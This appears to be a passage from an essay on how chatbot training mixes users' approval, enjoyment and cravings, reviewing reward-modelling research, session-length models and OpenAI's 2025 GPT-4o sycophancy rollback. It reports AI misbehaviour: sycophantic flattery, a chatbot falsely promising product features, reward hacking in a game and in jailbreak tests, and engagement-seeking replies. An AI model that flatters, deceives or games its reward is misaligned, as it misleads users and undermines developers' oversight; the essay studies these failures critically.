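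They also point out that developers often ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule to one that ranks responses by how many pairs they win. The plain answer would win both of its pairs and come first. The same opinions can therefore produce opposite rankings depending on whether developers take this data-cleaning step, which few people would think of as a choice between approval and pull.

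The Borda count also loses information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers, most of whom are well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users avoid a moment's irritation, but a few could lose their chance of going to college. Similarly, a rater who mildly prefers a witty answer and another who thinks it is dangerous each supply one label.

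One could instead average how much people value each response. In the two-answer example with 35% of labels expressing pull, the average difference is 0.65 × (−1) + 0.35 × 2, or +0.05, which favours the alluring answer. The Bradley–Terry score favours the plain one, because doubling a difference from 1 to 2 raises the preferred answer's chance of being chosen only from 73% to 88%. Averaging isn't obviously better, because it assumes that a unit of pull is worth as much as a unit of approval, and weighting strong feelings more heavily would also give cravings more influence.

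Training does rank responses by their average value if the hidden context acts like random noise that is equally large for every response. That assumption is reasonable for raters who sometimes press the wrong button, but poor for pull, which specifically favours alluring answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

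They tested the effect of mixing on a real dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used in training | Scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher | Identified the more helpful answer to an ordinary request |
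|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to recognise helpfulness but favoured harmful answers almost seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. This shows that a reward model trained on answers to two questions can learn a compromise between them that neither group of raters was asked to make. It isn't direct evidence about mixing approval with wanting, because a rater can approve of an answer either for being helpful or for being harmless.

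The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. In one version, the response text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when they combined the two. Mixing the labels therefore lowered the percentage, but the drop alone doesn't identify what was mixed. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) explains that infinitely many combinations of preferences can produce the same win rates. A 51.4% win rate could come from raters torn between approval and pull, or from raters who hardly care which answer they get.

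Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much value can be lost when a single score is used for people who want different things. They compared the average value users get from the trained policy with the highest average value any policy could give them. Suppose each person makes one comparison and would choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.995% of the time. Then, for any training method, there is some population of users that gets only about a fifth of the achievable value. RLHF can do even worse, especially when a limit keeps the policy close to its starting point. These are worst cases, and they concern disagreement between people. To apply the calculation to conflicting states in one person, we would again have to measure pull and approval on the same scale.

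Borda counts also have the advantage of favouring responses that do fairly well by every standard over responses that some raters love and others reject. An answer about knees that was both sensible and fairly lively might beat the other three. Critics complain that the rule rewards blandness, but that is a smaller problem than rewarding an alluring answer that delays the advice.

### When longer sessions make the user worse off

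A developer who trains on session length has a similar problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. It models each user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one deliberate. The user takes in a series of items, such as posts, videos or, for our purposes, chatbot replies.

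| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The average value of an item to the deliberate self, while it still wants more |
| W | The value of what the user could be doing instead, per item |
| q | The chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more |
| p | The chance that an item triggers the impulsive self, which automatically takes the next one |
| S | The user's net benefit (utility) from a session |
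| T | The length of the session, in items |

The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives a net benefit of v − W. After that, further items are worth nothing and cost the user W each. The chance of at least one extra item is p, of at least two p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) extra items on average. The expected utility and length are therefore:

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

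E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The deliberate self knows these averages and decides whether to visit. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away, so utility and length are both zero. The table shows the results for different values of p, with W = 1, q = 0.8 and v = 1.5 held fixed.

| p | Expected utility | Expected length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.714 | 0 | 7.5 |
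| Above 0.714 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Raising p always makes sessions longer, as long as the user keeps coming. A platform that maximises session length will therefore raise p until the user is just about to quit, when she gets nothing from her visits. Session length would rise steadily until she suddenly stopped coming.

Session length alone isn't enough to detect the problem, because a user also stays longer when she is still getting something out of the session. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.867, sessions also last 7.5 items on average, but the user's utility is 3.75.

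Engagement and utility can also rise together when an item that triggers the impulsive self is also more valuable to the deliberate self. A joke, for example, can make an explanation easier to remember. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.8p, with W and q as before. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 increases session length from 5 to 6 items and utility from 2.5 to 3.5. Beyond 0.5, length keeps rising but utility falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.856 and sessions last nearly 11 items. A developer who tested only small increases in p would correctly find that the longer sessions were better for users, but would be badly wrong to assume the same of larger increases.

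Kleinberg and colleagues proved that maximising session length is nearly as good as maximising utility if no item is very likely to trigger the impulsive self and all items have about the same value. They found that session length and utility can diverge even without impulsiveness. For example, someone who needs to fix a tap may watch eight long videos when one short one would be enough. Similarly, a chatbot could lengthen a session by answering a question in instalments.

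In this model, p works much like wanting, while the deliberate self combines desire with a judgement of how its time is best spent. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the deliberate self's preferences count, and they give no value to any pleasure in the extra items. A user who stays up late without regret might object. They also assume that users can estimate the value of a visit accurately and will stay away if it is negative. People with strong cravings don't always manage to stay away, so real users could keep visiting a product that makes them worse off.

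### Treating a means as an end

People also choose things they neither enjoy nor feel drawn to, because of what those things lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she likes vegetables or is only trying to be healthy. An AI assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case, but look for healthier ice cream in the second.

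The worked example has three states: a neutral state, a means and an end. An agent starts in the neutral state, worth 0 per step. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, say one in fifteen, of reaching the means, worth −1. From there it can stay or go on to the end, worth 20, after which it returns to the neutral state. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step.

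Suppose a reward model scores everything correctly except the means, which it scores at +1.5 instead of −1. By its scores, staying at the means earns 1.5 per step, while going round the cycle earns (1.5 + 20)/17, or about 1.3. The policy that scores best therefore stays at the means forever and really earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any score for the means above 1.25, a sixteenth of the end's value, would have this effect. As the end becomes more valuable and harder to reach, a smaller proportion of its value, wrongly credited to the means, is enough to keep the agent there.

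A reward model could easily make this mistake, because people look ahead when they judge unfinished behaviour. For example, participants in Knox and colleagues' study gave credit for bringing a van closer to its goal. If people choose by reward plus expected future reward, but the reward model is trained as if they choose by immediate reward alone, it can learn a state's future value as reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that the model learns the full future value as reward when people compare single steps from the same starting point, given unlimited data that connects all the states. In the example, the reward model would then score the means about 16.8 above the neutral state and the end only about 18.9 above it.

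Something similar has happened in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent with a learned reward model stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the model rewarded it for being there.

The argument also applies fairly well when someone desires a means and approves of an end. Suppose a woman wants to make up with her sister and asks a chatbot to draft a message. She desires the draft only because she thinks it will help, and she gives it a thumbs-up. The reward model gets no data on whether the sisters make up, so it gives all the credit to the draft. The error is severe when the end is rare and the means is easy to repeat. Here, the reconciliation happens once, outside the conversation, and the chatbot can offer to improve the message as often as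 she likes.

But drafting a message may be harmless or even pleasant, whereas the means in the example has a downside. The result also depends on the agent acting over many steps, so it fits a chatbot trained on whole conversations better than one trained on single replies. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of mixing means and ends is probably too strict for real settings. Their argument also doesn't explain why the runner is drawn to the story in the alluring answer about knees, since he isn't drawn to it as a means to something else.

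### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a company adds a new kind of feedback to a system that already combines several. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

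OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including measures of correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

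OpenAI's early assessment fits the two-answer example, in which a modest change in the mixture reverses the outcome. But it is not an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, and it doesn't show whether users enjoyed the flattery or sincerely approved of it, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did. OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal wasn't useless.

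The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. The model did well on standard evaluations, and users in A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups, seemed to like it. Those tests counted thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. If both the training data and the test mix approval with enjoyment, a model that has learned the wrong mixture can pass.

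OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2025, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. OpenAI had also begun suggesting breaks during long sessions. But it still monitored whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful to them.

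Press reports give return visits a larger role in the episode. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's summary of the same investigation says daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

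When training GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, OpenAI reported significant advances in reducing sycophancy. In October, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance. Scoring sycophancy separately makes sense because it lets a developer lower the value of agreement without discarding everything else that users' ratings convey.

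When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt by users who found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimated at around 100,000 people. Their preference had lasted for months, so it wasn't just a passing reaction to a pleasant reply. Like return visits in general, though, it could reflect attachment as much as approval.

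### What if the states usually agree?

A developer could reply that mixing the states should do little harm, because people mostly enjoy what they want and approve of what they enjoy. Soutschek and colleagues' trial partly supports this, as wanting and liking had a correlation of 0.71 across everyday items.

Suppose that pull and approval had a similar correlation of 0.7 across a chatbot's possible replies, and that both followed a bell curve. If a policy picked the reply with the most pull out of four, that reply's approval would be, on average, 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.0 if the policy picked by approval. With 100 replies, the figures would be about 1.8 and 2.5. The gap grows as the policy chooses from more replies, but people still approve of the chosen reply more than of an average one. Under these assumptions, mixing the two signals makes training less effective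 but doesn't make the chatbot worse.

The assumptions matter most for the extreme replies that strong optimisation finds. The correlation might hold for ordinary replies and fail for the most alluring ones, just as engagement and utility rose together in Kleinberg and colleagues' model only until p reached 0.5. This happened with Meta's chatbot, whose goodbyes were a good sign only until it learned in training to say them to people who weren't leaving.

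The harm from a conflict between approval and pull also depends on the strength of optimisation. The next table covers the runner's two answers and a second pair, in which approval favours one answer by 1 and pull favours the same answer by 2. It shows how often the trained chatbot gives the higher-scoring answer in each pair, if it was equally likely to give either one before training.

| Penalty weight β | Approval and pull agree | Approval and pull conflict (alluring answer) |
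|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 53% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 75% |
| 0.02 | Over 99.9% | 94% |

Mixing approval and pull does no harm when the two agree, however strong the optimisation. When they conflict, moderate optimisation does little harm in this example, because the score gap is small. A developer who stopped at β = 0.5 would get most of the benefit and almost none of the harm. That wouldn't work if more of the labels expressed pull, because the gap would be larger. The harm also depends on how often the chatbot gave the alluring answer to begin with. If it did so 1% of the time, tripling the odds would raise that to only about 3%.

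In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied a real conflict of this kind, between agreeing with a user's false belief and correcting it. They added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

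They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. Stronger optimisation therefore helps with most of these prompts, and the objection is right about them. But it makes replies to the rest worse, and a developer who looked only at the overall average might see an improvement.

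Average scores can also mislead, because strong optimisation depends on the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing replies usually score 0 but one in a hundred scores 3. On average, corrections score far higher. With β = 1, training makes the chatbot correct people more often. With β = 0.2, which is stronger optimisation, training favours agreement by about 220 to 1, because the few agreeing replies that score 3 outweigh all the corrections. Shapira and colleagues proved that such reversals are possible, so the result of a test at weak optimisation may not hold at a stronger setting.

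Sycophancy isn't the same as wanting, and a rater may prefer an agreeing reply because she shares the user's mistake. The researchers also wrote false beliefs into every prompt, so the 30–40% doesn't apply to everyday questions, many of which give the chatbot nothing to agree or disagree with. But people do ask chatbots about their quarrels, plans and suspicions, and in April 2025 the resulting flattery was so common that OpenAI decided within three days to withdraw its update.

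## Can feedback be collected so that they stay apart, and which should count?

OpenAI could train GPT-5 to be less sycophantic because it had a separate score for sycophancy. To target approval, enjoyment or pull separately, a developer would likewise need feedback that distinguishes them. Researchers have tried asking raters different questions, asking them later and interpreting their behaviour differently.

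### Changing the question

Whereas Knox's delivery van study looked for the formula that best fitted people's choices, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried to make people's choices fit a formula. Participants learned the scoring of a similar delivery game and then compared pairs of paths. The researchers steered some toward judging paths by total reward and others toward judging them by regret, and compared both groups with a control group.

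| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift toward total reward | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's total reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game and tested people in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

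The first method needs the true scores, which nobody has for chatbot replies, so it mainly shows how far people can be influenced. Training had a strong effect within one game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game exhausted people. Also, the control group's choices were already close to the regret formula, which left less room for a shift.

Rewording the question is the easiest method. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected outcomes, but this wording significantly shifted their choices toward regret.

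A better fit also does not guarantee a better reward model. People who had learned to judge by total reward made choices that fitted the formula well, but reward models trained on those choices performed poorly. Rewording the question affected choices less, yet the resulting reward models led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's.

It isn't clear whether these methods measure people's preferences or create them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is plausible for the reworded questions, because a path can have a good immediate outcome and still reflect a bad decision, so someone can honestly choose a different path for each question. Training people to calculate a number is different, because their answers then mainly show that they can do the calculation. This does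 no harm in the game, since the researchers had supplied the scoring. But a company that trained its chatbot raters to ignore charm would get labels unaffected by charm without knowing whether charm still influenced users, or whether it should.

The researchers also suggest deliberately collecting several sets of choices. People asked to judge outcomes would rate winning a lottery above losing, even if they judged the decision to buy the ticket a mistake. A developer could similarly ask users whether a reply was enjoyable, whether it was good advice and whether they want to continue. Participants in the several-week trials in Britain and America answered separate questions like these, and their answers differed in useful ways.

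But no question is likely to isolate wanting in the neuroscientists' sense. The cocaine users said both buttons were worthless, yet pressed one more than the other. Separate questions can distinguish reported enjoyment, desire and approval, but a developer who wants to detect wanting that users don't notice still has to study their behaviour.

### Changing the time

A rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast, and much of the information behind it came from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by raising the user's hopes. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters what would probably happen next before asking for their judgement.

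In the main test, a shopper asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see every feature. After the conversation, the shopper buys something or leaves, and a second AI model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution she needed. The rater judges the chatbot only after this simulation. For training, a language model played both the shopper and the rater.

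The method relies on keeping the simulation independent of what the chatbot says. A promise of 8K resolution may change what the shopper buys, but not what the simulated television does. The chatbot therefore gains nothing from false promises, even if the simulation is imperfect.

Liang and colleagues tested two trained chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

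| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, judged by returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the chatbots equally good. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the three televisions had it.

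Unlike waiting, simulation also lets a developer average many outcomes of the same advice, so one unlucky result matters less. And it can reveal a mistake that a real user would never have discovered, such as a false belief she still holds a month later.

The shopping test suits the method unusually well, though, because the researchers told participants what they needed, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. But if a woman asks how to make up with her sister, the simulation has to predict how the sister will react. If it always predicted forgiveness, the chatbot would learn to give advice that works only on forgiving sisters. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations with long-term effects will need more adaptive simulations.

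Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. A judgement made in hindsight is better informed, but it may also reflect some loyalty to the choice. Participants in the shopping test had little reason for such loyalty, since the needs weren't their own.

### Changing the inference

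Asking people takes effort, and most users never answer. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer what benefits people from when they return to a platform. They assume that "moreish" content brings people back soon but that its effect fades quickly, while useful content has an effect that lasts longer. The rate at which a user visits at a given moment is:

visit rate = μ + sum over past visits of [α₁β₁exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂exp(−β₂s)]

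Here μ is the user's usual rate of visits and s is the time since each past visit. A session triggers on average α₁ further visits through moreishness and α₂ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The effect of moreishness fades at rate β₁, and that of usefulness fades at a slower rate, β₂.

Suppose time is measured in days, β₁ is 4, β₂ is 1, and both α₁ and α₂ are 0.25. Right after a session, moreishness adds 1 to the visit rate and usefulness adds 0.25. A day later, they add about 0.02 and 0.09. Both trigger the same total number of visits, but moreishness triggers them sooner. With data on enough visits, a developer can work out which content brings users back quickly and which brings them back later, then recommend more of the content that brings them back later.

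Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible if their model is right and the two effects fade at different rates. They tested their method only on simulated users. It recovered the users' tastes well when the rates β₁ and β₂ were 4 and 1, but not when they were equal. One test used about a million visits by a single simulated user, which would take someone who opened a chatbot ten times a day about 280 years. They suggest pooling data from people with similar behaviour, which would make the method more practical but less personal.

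A larger problem is that the method labels the slow-fading part of a user's tendency to return "usefulness", although the data can't show why it fades slowly. Habit fades slowly too, and sensitised wanting can last for years, so the method could count a persistent craving as a benefit. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. Conversely, if the rug's owner has no reason to come back once the wine stain is gone, the method would give the chatbot little credit for helping to remove it.

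The researchers reply that earlier studies found a positive correlation between usefulness and long-term retention, so their estimates should at least be a better guide than clicks. That may be true on average, but not for users whose wants no longer match what benefits them, and accuracy matters most for those users. A company could check by asking a sample of returning users whether they were glad they had come back.

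### Changing the model

If a developer does have separate feedback for approval and pull, it can train a separate reward model on each and combine the scores with explicit weights. Take the runner with the sore knee. The alluring answer scored 1 lower than the plain one for approval and 2 higher for pull. If approval gets a weight of w and pull gets the rest, the alluring answer's lead is:

−w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 3w

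The plain answer wins if approval gets more than two-thirds of the weight. When one reward model learned from mixed labels, which answer won depended on how many labels happened to express each state. Here someone has to choose the weight w, and anyone who knows its value can object to it.

But the feedback can't determine w, and any test for choosing it already favours one of the states. A developer could try several values and keep the one that brings back the most users, but that would make return visits the real target, just as keeping the value that users rate highest a month later would make later approval the target. The two scores also have no common unit, so a gap of 1 in approval needn't matter as much as a gap of 1 in pull.

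In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) try to estimate two scores from data platforms already have: "enrichment", an item's lasting value to a user, and "temptation", its immediate appeal. Choices and ratings both mix the two, but their model assumes that ratings give enrichment more weight, because people reflect more when they rate a film than when they pick one.

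The estimates depend on how much the weights on enrichment and temptation differ between ratings and choices. In this made-up example, choices are always 25% enrichment and 75% temptation, and the last two columns make different assumptions about ratings.

| | Rating score | Choice score | Enrichment if ratings are 75% enrichment | Enrichment if ratings are 60% enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 5 | 7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
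| Video B | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

From the same data, Video A is more enriching under the first assumption and Video B under the second. In their simulations, Anwar and colleagues estimate these weights along with everything else, and their method outperformed recommendations based on clicks or ratings alone. They also tested it with real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but had to simulate the clicks and assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. The test therefore couldn't check whether ratings are more reflective than choices.

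Their model does give a good reason not to ignore temptation. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. A recommendation is only valuable if someone uses it. Suppose the plain answer about knees is worth 10 to the runner but he reads it only half the time, while the alluring one is worth 8 and he reads it 90% of the time. If an unread answer is worth nothing, the alluring answer is worth 7.2 on average and the plain one 5. Pull can therefore be useful for getting good answers read, even if it deserves no weight in itself.

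Anwar and colleagues don't say what enrichment consists of. It stands for whatever users genuinely want to optimise, which could be their stated preferences or their long-term benefit, so someone still has to decide which to use.

### Approval that a chatbot can win by deception

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed making approval the target. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its operator "would consider" good "upon reflection", rather than pursuing a goal of its own, such as a clean rug or a happy user.

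Reflection matters because people approve of many things they would reject if they knew more. Cheng and colleagues' participants called a flattering chatbot objective and fair. If a chatbot aims to get a high rating, it can do so by deceiving the rater. The 2026 essay *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* draws on an analysis by the researcher Abram Demski to explain how Christiano's idea could avoid this problem. The agent should judge each plan by what the person would think of it now, before the plan has affected her.

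For example, to get a five-star rating, a chatbot might consider telling a woman that she treated her sister fairly. She would probably give it that rating afterwards, but she would object if someone described the plan to her in advance, so an agent that followed her present judgement would reject the plan. The essay compares this with a man who admires an honest friend and wants the friend to think him honest. He could trick the friend into thinking so, but he imagines what the friend would say about the trick and feels ashamed of the idea.

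The essay raises two difficulties and offers no solution to either. Nobody can inspect the millions of plans an AI system might consider, so the system needs a learned imitation of the person's judgement, and the imitation may be wrong in cases that matter. The system may also produce ideas that the person doesn't understand, in which case her present judgement is of little use.

An ordinary reward model already learns to imitate human judgements, usually ones people made after reading a reply. Getting closer to Christiano's target would require judgements from people who knew how the reply was produced and what it left out. Even then, people could disagree about how much reflection "upon reflection" requires. A woman who thinks about her quarrel for an hour may side with her sister, then change her mind again after a week.

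### Desires that the product creates

A developer could instead try to give people what they desire. This respects people's aims without requiring anyone to decide which aims are good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most alignment work takes some version of this approach, which it calls preferentist. The approach assumes that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that these preferences represent their values well enough, and that an AI system should therefore satisfy those preferences.

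Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and can't always put those values on one scale. Someone deciding whether to move abroad for a job may have no fixed way to weigh her career against her parents, but a single reward score would still imply one. They think reward models suit narrow tasks, where people are willing to make such trade-offs, better than general assistants.

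They also note that people make mistakes, so inferring their desires from behaviour requires guessing which actions reflect what they want. Without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits both the theory that people are trying to satisfy their preferences and the absurd theory that they are trying to frustrate them.

Even a correctly measured desire may be a poor target because of where it came from. A man who has given up on making friends may ask only for a chatbot that is available at night. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that a person has adjusted to what he thinks he can get. A product can also create desires. In the British trial, a month with a warm chatbot made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship. A developer who measured satisfied desires would count supplying that companionship as a success, even though the product had helped create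 the demand.

Kanwal and Tran treat changes of this kind as central to alignment. They describe preferences as layers of momentary wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain sort of person, and broad values. All of these can change, partly through using an AI system. A system that satisfies people's preferences might be serving the aims they already had, or it might have changed those aims into ones that are easier to satisfy.

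It then matters which moment's preferences a developer counts. Kanwal and Tran discuss earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which found that RLHF favours the preferences people have after an interaction, while methods that learn from demonstrations favour earlier ones. A cautious rule would let a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes that test, so a system following this rule would often do nothing and could hardly help anyone develop a new taste, such as for opera.

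Kanwal and Tran think it is impossible to stop AI systems from influencing people, so they propose limits on the influence. One limit is on conflict between a person's layers of preference, and another is on how much she would object in hindsight to what happened. But the influence may have shaped her later judgment. Someone who has spent a year with a flattering chatbot may sincerely endorse the year because she now thinks that only the chatbot understands her. Kanwal and Tran want separate limits on manipulation, but their framework is a mathematical sketch without measurements or agreed limits.

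It would help to compare people's judgements from before and after they use a chatbot. If a woman wanted more confidence before she started and is glad to have it afterwards, both judgements support the change. If she wanted to keep her friends and now thinks she can do without them, the disagreement is a reason to investigate but not proof that she is wrong, since people sometimes outgrow friends.

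### Welfare, which nobody can measure reply by reply

Perhaps a chatbot should aim at whatever makes people's lives go better, whether or not they want or approve of it. For someone who thinks pleasure is what makes life go well, this means liking. Others would include health, friendship or knowledge. Kanwal and Tran take a broad view. Their ultimate target is a person's true well-being over time, including both flourishing and satisfied preferences, and they accept that nobody can observe it directly.

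Pleasure is easier to measure than welfare as a whole, but every way of measuring it in people is imperfect. Ratings can reflect wanting as well as pleasure, and facial movements and brain signals are ambiguous. Asking people during a conversation how much they are enjoying it is probably the best available method, though frequent questions would interrupt that enjoyment.

Welfare in the broader sense changes slowly and for many reasons. In the British trial, even a month of conversations produced no detectable difference in emotional health between warm and cold chatbots. A reward model has to score individual replies, but the effect of one reply would be far too small to detect, so a company can't realistically collect a million labels for how much each reply improved someone's life. It can still use welfare to compare whole versions of a product, as the trial did, and withdraw a version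 that makes people lonelier.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences as the target with standards suited to the system's social role, such as that of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate those standards. A pharmacist, for example, follows standards that customers, doctors and lawmakers can all defend, and within them she helps the customer get what he came for. She doesn't try to satisfy his cravings or maximise his happiness.

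Raters can apply a standard of this kind, as NVIDIA's annotators already do. The developer asks whether the reply is what a good assistant would say. This gets the rater's approval without claiming anything about her other feelings or treating her answer as her all-things-considered preference. But a company usually writes the standard by itself, and users disagree about what it should contain. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people in PRISM wanted human-like chatbots with strict guardrails, while others rejected one or both. They mention a proposed compromise, "personalisation within bounds", which would let people adapt a chatbot to their tastes as long as it kept to shared rules.

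A role standard also allows different feedback to count for different uses. Someone who asks for a bedtime story mainly wants to enjoy it, so her enjoyment is good evidence that the chatbot did its job. For advice about a sore knee, enjoyment is weak evidence, and an informed judgement after the knee has had time to heal is much better. Roles like these don't seem to require making people want to keep talking, although a tutor may need to do so somewhat to get a bored pupil through the lesson.

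### Is this paternalism?

If a developer gives clicks and long sessions less weight because they might reflect craving, users can fairly question its right to do so. Adults are allowed to stay up late, eat badly and enjoy flattery. Some of PRISM's participants described guardrails as censorship. The late-night user who has no regrets could reasonably be annoyed by a chatbot that became duller after midnight to protect her.

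Anwar and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using a student who is putting off studying for an exam. Their algorithm might recommend an informational video about language models, which would probably bore him enough that he goes back to studying. He might be grateful, but the platform has decided what he should be doing and steered him toward it without telling him. It may also be mistaken, since he could have already finished studying.

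One reply, from Kanwal and Tran, is that no design is neutral, because any system that structures people's choices will encourage some and discourage others. A platform that maximises session length also influences how the student spends the evening, and does so for its own benefit. They add that schools and public health services deliberately shape preferences, for example by discouraging smoking.

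This reply shows that developers can't avoid influencing people, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. In a democracy, voters can replace the officials who run a public health service, but a chatbot's users mostly have no say in how a company trains it. A better reply is that the approval a company gives weight to can be the user's own. The company can ask her how she wants to use the product and then help her do that, which requires no theory of how she should live and is paternalistic only if the company overrules her answer.

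Suppose the late-night user asks the chatbot one afternoon to stop suggesting new topics after eleven, then at one in the morning tells it to carry on. The chatbot could refuse, holding her to her afternoon judgement, or it could obey and ignore the earlier request, so that what she wants in the moment always prevails. It could also remind her of what she asked for and why, and then do what she says. She may still stay up until two, but the company will have two separate pieces of feedback from her, which it shouldn't average.
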